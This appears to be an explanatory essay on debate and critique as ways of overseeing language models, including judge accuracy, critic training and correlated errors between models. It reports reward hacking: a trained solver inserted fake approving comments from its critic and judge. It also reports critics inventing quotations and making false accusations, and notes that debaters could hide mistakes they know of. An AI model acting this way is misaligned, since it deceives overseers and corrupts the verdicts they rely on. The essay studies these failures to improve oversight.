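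In the debate version, each expert had to defend its original answer for five rounds. Jiang and colleagues propose a version they call disagreement resolution, in which the experts try to find the truth together. After reading the other's reasoning, each expert lists the points where they disagree, says who has the stronger argument on each, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then gives a verdict.

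The judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. Exactly one of the two experts was right on each question, so debate did no better than picking between their answers at random, which would have scored 50%. The judges scored 57.0% when they read arguments that the experts had written independently. Always trusting the expert that was right more often would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the procedures.

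Part of the gain from disagreement resolution could therefore have come from the weaker expert adopting the stronger one's answer. Jiang and colleagues checked this by resampling the questions so that each expert was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still did better than debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, averaging about 59% against 42%, so that can't explain the whole gain.

Much of the improvement seems to come from taking the decision away from the judge. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, so the judge usually had no alternative to consider. When they agreed, the judge whose verdicts Jiang and colleagues tallied accepted their answer almost every time. Most of the remaining errors must be cases in which one expert started with the correct answer and gave it up. Disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges most. Debate did slightly better with stronger judges,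 probably because they could learn from the experts' disagreement.

One of the puzzles shows how easily an expert can give up the right answer. The task was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and to pick the correct intermediate result. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7. Claude started with 3/7 and GPT-4o with 6. After one turn they had swapped answers, because GPT-4o had accepted the correct solution and Claude had dropped it as too complicated. They swapped back on the second turn and agreed on 3/7 on the third, so stopping one turn earlier would have left them in disagreement.

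The 62.1% applies only to questions on which the experts disagreed and one of them was right. There were 620 such cases, 367 for one pair of experts and 253 for the other. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many questions they started with, so we can't tell how many cases this selection removed. The removed cases include those where both experts were right, in which an overseer loses nothing, and those where both gave the same wrong answer, in which there is no disagreement to resolve and the error goes undetected.

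The hardest cases for an overseer are those in which the experts gave two different wrong answers. An overseer can't distinguish these from the 620 cases that Jiang and colleagues kept, because the overseer can see that two experts disagree but not whether one of them is right. If one of the two were right in only 80% of real disagreements, the 62.1% would fall to about 50%, even if the procedure worked just as well.

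### More candidates

Letting more answers into the debate raises coverage, but each extra false answer gives the judge another chance to go wrong. In the example of 100 questions, including all the candidates would raise coverage from 82% to 92%. Suppose the model never produces more than five candidates, all five debate at once, and the judge picks the true answer only if it looks better than each of its four rivals. If mistakes about different rivals are independent, the judge's accuracy is its accuracy on a single pair raised to the fourth power.

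| Judge's accuracy on one pair | Right answers with the top two | Right answers with five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74 | 60 |
| 95% | 78 | 75 |
| 98% | 80 | 85 |
| 100% | 82 | 92 |

On these assumptions, the extra candidates help only if the judge is right on more than about 96% of pairs. Adding candidates probably does less harm than these assumptions imply, because some false answers are easy to dismiss and a judge who rejects one false answer will often reject similar ones. Still, a weak judge may do better with a short list that sometimes omits the correct answer than with a long one that usually includes it.

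Drawing more responses from the model may eventually produce the right answer, but someone still has to recognise it. As *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out, if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only make that answer's lead more secure. The set of candidate answers can be small, since in Ma and Zhang's tests the five most common answers included the right one nearly as often as the full set did. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) uses only four samples and hides from the verifier how many of them gave each answer. This keeps the verifier from just following the majority, but it also withholds information that should make it cautious about overturning the most common answer.

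Asking for better rankings may also help. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025), the model ranks several answers in each response instead of giving just one, and the least popular answers drop out round by round. In one example, the answer that won an ordinary majority vote lost the final round five to three. An overseer who used such rankings to choose the two debaters' answers would still need only one debate.

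### Tournaments

A tournament can include more candidates while the judge compares only two at a time. In a knockout among five answers, the true one has to win two or three matches, depending on where it starts. With a judge who is right on 95% of pairs, that gives about 81 right answers in the example, against 78 with the top two and 75 with all five at once. The knockout takes four debates instead of one, and debating every pair would take ten.

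Using language models as judges increases the number of judgements needed, because they tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) deals with this by comparing each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and keeping the preference only if it stays the same. Otherwise it picks one of the two answers at random. Comparing every pair among five answers then takes 20 judgements.

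Scoring each answer separately would take less work, since five answers would need only five scores, but the scores may be too coarse to tell the answers apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses separately used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time, and among four responses there was almost always a tie for first place. Asking directly which of two responses was better, with a tie allowed, led to better choices. But a tournament still picks a wrong answer when every candidate is wrong, as happens on 8 of the 100 questions in the example.

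### Allowing the judge to reject both answers

A judge who may answer "neither" can reject both answers when both are wrong, so refuting one would no longer be enough to establish the other. In the example with the top two answers, a perfect judge would still get 82 questions right, but would mark the other 18 as unsolved instead of accepting a wrong answer.

An imperfect judge will sometimes reject a true answer. Suppose the judge says "neither" in 12 of the 18 pairs where both answers are wrong and in 8 of the 82 pairs that contain the truth. An overseer then avoids 12 wrong answers and may lose 8 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, as it might in medicine, but not if someone has to redo every unsolved question by hand.

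A tie differs from a verdict of "neither" because a tie shows only that the judge can't separate the answers, not whether an overseer should use either of them. The tournament paper allows a verdict of no preference because both answers may be right or both may be wrong. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which uses debates modelled on those of Khan and colleagues for questions without an agreed answer, the judge may also declare a tie.

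A judge has to decide whether each answer is good enough before it can reject both, and comparing answers gives little practice in that. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) studied three models that assign probabilities to a list of choices. When several choices were correct, the models put most of the probability on one of them, so a low probability didn't mean that a choice was wrong. Asking a separate yes/no question about each choice, which should avoid this problem, made the models less likely to identify the exact set of correct choices in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

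An experiment can show how useful a "neither" verdict is only if both answers are sometimes wrong. Jiang and colleagues allowed some of their judges to favour neither expert, but one expert was right in every case they kept, so rejecting both original answers was always a mistake. Elasky and colleagues provide a better test because their judge rules on a single proposed answer and the proposer and critic can both lose, although their critic offers no rival answer.

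The debaters also need a reason to say that both answers are wrong. If a verdict of "neither" counts as a loss for both, each will avoid arguments that might lead to it. If it counts as a draw, a debater who expects to lose can gain by pointing out a mistake that undermines both answers, such as the misread timestamp. That debater can also gain by raising groundless doubts, so the judge would need to be good at telling these from real mistakes.

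### Choosing a dissimilar rival

The runner-up is often similar to the top answer. An overseer could instead pick a rival that rests on different evidence. In the outage story, the overseer could pick the expired certificate, and the debater defending it would have a reason to question the timestamp.

The overseer would not know in advance which premise the rival should avoid, but could look for answers that came from a different method or a different model. Ma and Zhang tested programs as a different method, and rescues outnumbered regressions at every setting, though many programs didn't produce a usable answer. When five of the eight additional responses had to agree, those from a more accurate model overturned 41% of the wrong votes, compared with 4.5% for the original model's own. Some of the replacements were also wrong, and the combination was never clearly better than the more accurate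 model by itself. Different models may also make the same mistake.

Choosing a dissimilar answer over the runner-up also reduces coverage. In the example, the runner-up is right on 12 questions, and all the lower-ranked answers together are right on 10. An overseer who replaces the runner-up with one of those lower-ranked answers loses the chance to correct the model on 12 questions and gains it on only some of the other 10. If the judge can handle three candidates, it would usually be better to keep the runner-up and add the dissimilar answer as a third.

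## Critique without a rival answer

An overseer can avoid choosing a rival answer by asking "is A wrong?" instead of "A or B?". The alternative to A then includes every other answer, even those nobody has thought of, and the possibility that the question was mistaken.

In the example of 100 questions, a debate against the runner-up can correct at most 12 of the model's 30 errors, whereas a critic could in principle expose all 30. But rejecting an answer doesn't supply a better one, so even a perfect judge ends up with 70 right answers and 30 unsolved questions. Critique is therefore better suited to deciding which answers to trust, or to reward in training, than to replacing wrong ones. Suppose an imperfect judge rejects 20 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones. Of the 73 answers it accepts, 63 (86%) are right, compared with 70% without critique.

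All this depends on the critic finding a flaw and the judge confirming it, which is much easier on some tasks than on others. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models on several small tasks for which a program can check critiques. In one, the model receives a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" and has to make each letter true or false so that every condition holds. A critique names a condition that fails. The judge only has to check the three letters in that condition, and doesn't learn which values would have worked. In another task, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique has to name a wrong digit and give the correct one.

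The critique of the sum offers a rival to part of the answer, and so do many ordinary objections. A critic who says that the server's log uses universal time replaces one reading of the log with another, even without knowing what took the website down. So a critique may need a rival to some part of an answer even when it offers no alternative to the whole.

### Helping people find flaws

In the main experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people looked for faults in a summary that answered a question about a long passage. Those who also saw eight critiques written by a model found about 50% more faults. To check that the faults were real, the researchers had some writers deliberately put a hard-to-spot flaw in their summaries and record what it was. Readers with critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, against 27% for readers without them.

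The writers considered 71% of the readers' criticisms valid when the readers had help and 73% when they didn't. Because readers with help made more criticisms, they also made more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2 without help.

Most of the model's critiques were about omissions. In one example, a story about a quiet king ends by revealing that he is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The summary of the setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game. That description may be accurate, so the critique depends on a view of what a good summary includes.

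Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models can tell that an answer is flawed with how well they can explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was smaller in larger models. If a model recognises a bad answer but can't explain the problem, the judge has nothing to check.

### Inserting bugs on purpose

Training a critic requires knowing whether a critique found the real problem, which is hard when nobody knows what the problem is. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so that the problems would be known in advance. The contractors recorded each bug as though they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers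 used the rankings to train a new critic, CriticGPT.

The alternative here is the unaltered code, which the critic never sees and doesn't have to reproduce. The bug is the difference between the two versions, so the contractors know what to look for in a critique. They agreed with each other more often about which critique was better when they had a recorded bug than when they compared critiques of ordinary faulty code. But a bug already in ChatGPT's code appears in both versions, so the contractor's record of the change doesn't include it.

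Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs all came from answers in which a person had already noticed a clear problem, so they provide little evidence about errors that people miss.

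Training on inserted bugs also changed which errors the critic reported. Compared with ChatGPT, the trained critic did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned not to report many kinds of error that contractors had seldom inserted. McAleese and colleagues partly made up for this with a search that produced longer critiques. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, so the researchers didn't conclude that inserting bugs was a mistake.

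The evidence on errors that people miss comes from ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one of these answers, another person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison slightly overstates how much the critic's explanations helped, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, though flagging suspicious answers is also useful.

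McAleese and colleagues also tested critiques on a choice between two answers. They collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the critics were too weak for these problems, since ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce one correct solution and the critics had only one attempt at each critique.

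### When a critic helps the judge

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues ran experiments on errors that models make on their own. A proposer answers a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, a critic from the same model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge rules on the answer. The critic commits to its position before the speeches begin, and both sides can win, so the critic has no reason to attack a solution it considers correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer.

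The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct answers and a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that calls everything correct does badly. They also had a model review a sample of the verdicts to see whether the judge had done its own checking. The last two columns of the table show the figure without a critic "to" the figure with one.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all verdicts | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking |
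|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 16.0% to 8.7% | 99% to 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% to 8.3% | 88% to 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% to 18.5% | 100% to 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 13.5% to 13.5% | 82% to 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 13.3% to 14.9% | 67% to 53% |

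The critic helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points. They came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

In one programming task, the program had to build a tree of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or report that no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the root, but the program refused only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge checked the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, then accepted the program. After the critic gave the true minimum, the judge tried three points and a total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge could reject it without seeing a correct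 program.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less on its own once it had a critic's opinion to read. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was 0, but the judge dismissed the objection by describing a special rule for 0 that the program didn't contain.

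When the 122B model that acted as critic also replaced Qwen as the judge, the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the stronger judge did better without a critic and about the same with one. This supports the condition about relative ability. But both conditions failed together in the two unsuccessful pairings, so it is unclear which mattered more, and the researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a mathematics setting and puts more weight on the judge being above some threshold of ability. The two accounts are compatible if a judge has to be good enough to check an objection but not so good that it would have found the flaw anyway.

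Rebuttals had no measurable effect. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after the critic's opening as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. An overseer who only wants a verdict could therefore save money by asking for just one critique. The result doesn't show whether rebuttals are useful in training, where the solver and critic adapt to the judge.

### Training against a frozen judge

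Training on a judge's verdicts works only as long as the verdicts track correctness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports that they don't when a model judges an answer without a reference to compare it with. The training runs of Kenton and colleagues show what can happen then. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge ruled on each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of rulings in its favour. In the version with a critic, the critic earned the remaining share.

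In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in that order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. A solver trained without a critic assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. The order would then depend only on which of letters 1 to 7 remained, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there is one order without letter 9 and k + 1 orders with it, for a total of k + 2. Adding these totals for every possible set of the first seven letters gives 704.

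The solver had padded its solution with approving comments written as if by the critic and the judge, and the judge accepted its answer of 128. A critic could have refuted that answer without working out the correct one, 704, just by pointing out that all 128 orders include letter 9, which might already have been typed.

Training with a critic reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is modest, but Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the fact that accuracy held steady after the peak with a critic and fell without one. Someone without the true answers couldn't tell when to stop training, so this stability makes the critic more useful than the difference between the peaks suggests.

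They also tested whether a second answer could replace the critic. The judge saw two solutions from the same model and picked the better one. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that saw only one solution, because the judge comparing two solutions chose on grounds other than correctness. The experiment was preliminary, but it is evidence against assuming that any comparison will make a judge more careful.

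The researchers penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, to stop the critic from winning by writing at length. The limits kept the game balanced, but they also make it harder to explain a subtle mistake. Some mistakes need little explanation. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver had found the minimum of an expression by assuming a quantity could take a particular value. The critic explained in a few sentences why it couldn't, and the judge rejected the answer although neither side gave the true minimum.

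A single critique was less effective with a much weaker judge, which had to answer briefly and without reasoning first. Adding a rebuttal by the solver raised accuracy almost to its level with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training, or with weak judges, than Elasky and colleagues' results suggest. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals with their ordinary judge either.

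A separate test, in which the critic trained on the true answers, suggests that persuading the judge is harder than spotting mistakes. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

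### What counts as wrong

Asking "is A wrong?" removes the need to choose a rival answer, but someone still has to decide what counts as wrong. In Kenton and colleagues' game, the judge rules only on the final number, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning does not count as an error.

The database may have brought down the website even though the model inferred this from the misread timestamp. A critic who points out the misreading refutes the model's argument, but "database overload" is still the right answer, so the judge should reject the critic's conclusion. To know that, the judge would have to diagnose the outage independently. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Once a critic has found a flaw in the reasoning, the judge can no longer rely on the solver's number and may have to work out the correct one from scratch, which removes some of the advantage of debate.

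An overseer could instead ask whether every step is sound. The judge would then need to check only the disputed step, and the misread timestamp would count as an error regardless of what caused the outage. But this standard would also reject a correct diagnosis because of a slip that didn't affect it.

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics problems out of their main experiments because the two standards repeatedly gave different results. In one trial debate, the solver claimed without proof that a certain sequence gave the largest possible ratio, and the critic accepted the claim and went on to the arithmetic. The final number was correct, so scoring by final answers would count the review as good. In another debate, the solver misinterpreted the problem and gave a wrong answer of 300, which the critic approved after verifying the calculation.

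Programming has a similar problem, because a program can satisfy the written specification and fail the tests. One task in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming problems, asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten days, and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test. In an earlier experiment on this benchmark, debate had raised the share of test-failing programs that the judge accepted from 30% to 90%. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty tests and unclear specifications. When they had models review all 1,140 tasks, they found at least one problem in 646, most often a specification with more than one reasonable reading.

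The claim "this program is incorrect" means different things depending on whether the program is judged against its specification or its tests. A critic may correctly predict that a program will fail its tests even if it meets its specification. Debating the code won't settle which standard should apply unless the rules also let the debaters question the standard.

### Criticisms of correct answers

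A critic that has to argue that an answer is wrong will sometimes have no valid objection. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded it when the judge rejected them. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Against the weaker judge, it made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

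McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. For example, CriticGPT correctly flagged a program's check on file locations as insecure, but it also flagged opening a file in read-only mode as a possible source of vulnerabilities. Contractors who edited the model's critiques removed some of these comments. The edited critiques had fewer false claims than the model's own, but people working without a model made far fewer still. The right balance depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A programmer may lose only a few minutes checking one, but training that rewards false alarms will teach the model to raise more of them.

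In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had models debate only whether a response contained an error, with one debater assigned to argue that it did and the other that it didn't. For four of six pairs of models, debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better of the two models alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors. Debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. The judge missed many more errors than a single model did, so false defences probably did more damage than false criticisms. Chen and colleagues got better results by asking debaters to admit each other's correct points and to support their claims with exact quotations, which a program checked.

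The critics in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues were free to agree, and they had the opposite weakness. Depending on the pairing, they approved 22% to 53% of the wrong answers, but objected to 1% to 16% of the correct ones. False objections were more common in programming than in the puzzles. One critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updates a counter, and reported a wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. A judge who could run the program would catch this immediately, but the judges in these experiments couldn't run programs.

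When the critics approved a wrong answer, it was usually because they had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. A model that reviewed the transcripts found this in at least 85% of such cases. On the puzzles, for example, a critic might adopt the proposer's rule and check only whether the proposer had applied it correctly. The question put to these critics allowed any objection, but they still didn't object to the framing.

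## Mistakes that both sides share

A debate directs the judge's attention to the points on which the two sides disagree. When a critic adopts the proposer's reading of a problem, as critics often did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the two sides never dispute that reading. More skilful argument doesn't help, because both sides use their skill on the points they dispute. It may even do harm, because a judge who sees two capable opponents take something for granted has a reason to believe it.

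The misread timestamp in the outage story could go unchallenged because the models are alike. If both learned from similar text that server logs usually record local time, each will make the mistake independently. Or one debater may be able to identify the clock the log uses but not mention it because its answer depends on the misreading. The person asking can also introduce a false premise. If the monitor was faulty and the website never went down, both debaters explain an outage because the engineer asked them to.

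A model with different tendencies might catch a misreading that both debaters share. But swapping models doesn't help if a debater gains by staying silent about the mistake, or if the rules forbid both debaters from rejecting the question.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, while picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the Helm questions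 that both got wrong.

More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. On Helm, the researchers' regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. On HuggingFace, the same difference in accuracy adds 5 points, which is less than a shared company or architecture adds.

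The comparison with random picking probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would mislead unrelated readers too. This hardly matters for an overseer, since a mistake that two models share is equally well hidden whether the cause is a tricky question or their training.

Another complication is that accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

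(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The similarity score compares two models' observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option, with the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree 81.3% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agreed 87% of the time, their score would be about 0.30, where 0 means they are no more alike than independent models.

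Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

Similarity also affected judging. Nine models graded answers from 39 others without seeing the correct ones, and each gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. In a debate, such a judge may share the mistake that a debater points out.

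Taking a vote among many models doesn't eliminate shared mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a debate that let dissenting models argue their case could in principle beat the vote, if the overseer could tell which dissenters to believe.

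A model's confidence may not reliably show which of its answers are wrong. In a small test on 46 graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models tended to be highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes/no questions. That figure somewhat overstates how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

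### The rate of false agreement

What an overseer needs to know is how many errors a second model would leave unflagged. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study this in a simple setting, where two models separately judge the same claims as true or false. They call it false agreement when both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share of false claims that both accept is

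p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(p<sub>1</sub>(1−p<sub>1</sub>))·√(p<sub>2</sub>(1−p<sub>2</sub>))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlated errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If the better model errs only where the other does, both accept 5%. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the second case has ten times as many hidden errors.

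| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Better model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The correlation can't exceed 0.69 here, because the weaker model also makes mistakes that the better one doesn't. A correlation that sounds moderate can therefore mean that a second opinion is nearly useless.

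If both debaters are copies of one model and reach identical verdicts, neither exposes the other's errors. But in practice, giving a copy the role of critic changes what it finds. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments objected to many of their own model's wrong answers.

### Claims that can't both be true

Calculating the rate of false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, and an overseer usually doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this problem by using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself. If two models each accept both, they must have accepted the same falsehood, and the overseer can know this without working out which claim is false.

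But if both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", each is consistent and wrong. The overseer can't tell from their verdicts alone whether both models are right or both are wrong.

In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the test certifies 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4, in which at least one model rejected the true claim. An overseer who knows only the verdicts can conclude that the models share an error on at least 6% of pairs. More verdicts of the same kind can't certify the other 4, because the verdicts would be the same if the opposite claim in each pair were true.

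Gorbett and colleagues ran the test on 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, correcting for the models' tendency to answer "yes" too often. On three datasets covering reading comprehension, inference and film review classification, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but the test could certify only 2% to 11%. A model that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently contradicts itself less, so the test certifies fewer of its errors even if the model makes just as many.

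This test would miss errors like the misread timestamp. Given the claims "the connections failed before the outage" and "the connections failed after the outage", two models that read the log's timestamps as local time will both accept "before" and reject "after", so the test won't catch them. It only catches models that are confused about the order of events. The test can also fail if there was no outage, because both claims are then false, and a model that accepts exactly one of them will look consistent but be wrong.

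### What truth probes add

An overseer with access to a model's activations can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from those internal values whether a claim is true. Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, and one might accept a claim in its written answer while representing it internally as false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore tested whether probes share fewer errors than written answers. They set the thresholds so that both methods classified the same share of claims as true, since a method that accepts more claims will also accept more falsehoods.

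Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' answers. This improvement came almost entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, which lowered the chance term p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. A second kind of probe gave a similar reduction, although its errors were more strongly correlated than those of the answers. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers trained them on claims labelled true or false and gave the models no such help with their answers.

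Probes can also help identify which agreed claims to recheck. The researchers trained a detector to pick out shared errors among the claims that both probes accepted. On familiar kinds of claim, it ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar datasets, that fell to about 64%. A simpler method, which needs no further labels, ranks claims by the confidence of the less certain probe. Of the 10% of agreed claims it ranked most doubtful, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all agreed claims.

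The detector worked as well with one model's activations as with both, so comparing the two models doesn't seem to add any information about shared errors. In the outage example, low confidence in the order of events would give the engineer a reason to check the clock, but there would be no such warning if the model had misread the log with full confidence.

These experiments used fixed claims, and the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it. They suspect that errors may correlate more when one model checks text another wrote, as happens in most debates.

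### Pairing models from different families

Using two models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested two kinds of probe on models from five families. With one kind, moving from pairs within a family to pairs across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. That rise disappeared when the researchers left out two families that were each represented by a single, less accurate model.

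Correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement, so a modest drop in correlation reduced false agreement by about one percentage point. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more useful than going by who developed the models.

Correlation matters more when models are more accurate, because the chance that independent models are wrong together falls quickly as error rates fall. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the researchers' measure, the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Across the six leading commercial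 models tested, errors correlated about as strongly between providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40).

Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (a correlation of 0.07), but the small models were wrong much more often. We can use the formula with the average figures from Hossain and colleagues to estimate roughly how much an overseer gains by adding a second judge to a leading model that is wrong on 11% of cases.

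| Second judge | Both wrong | First judge's error exposed | Total disagreements to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 5.5% | 5.5% | 11% |
| A small open-weight model | 4.8% | 6.2% | 35% |

The small model exposes slightly more errors, but the overseer must investigate three times as many disagreements. This might be worthwhile where a missed error would be very harmful. The comparison also shows why low correlation is a poor criterion by itself, since the errors of a judge that picked at random wouldn't correlate with any other judge's.

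### When a debater knows better

If a debater notices a mistake but doesn't mention it, the mistake stays hidden just as it would if the debater had made it too. When both answers depend on the same false premise, a debate could therefore leave more errors hidden than the formula predicts from the models' separate verdicts. It could also leave fewer hidden, because a debater searching the log for evidence may notice something it would have missed when giving a quick verdict.

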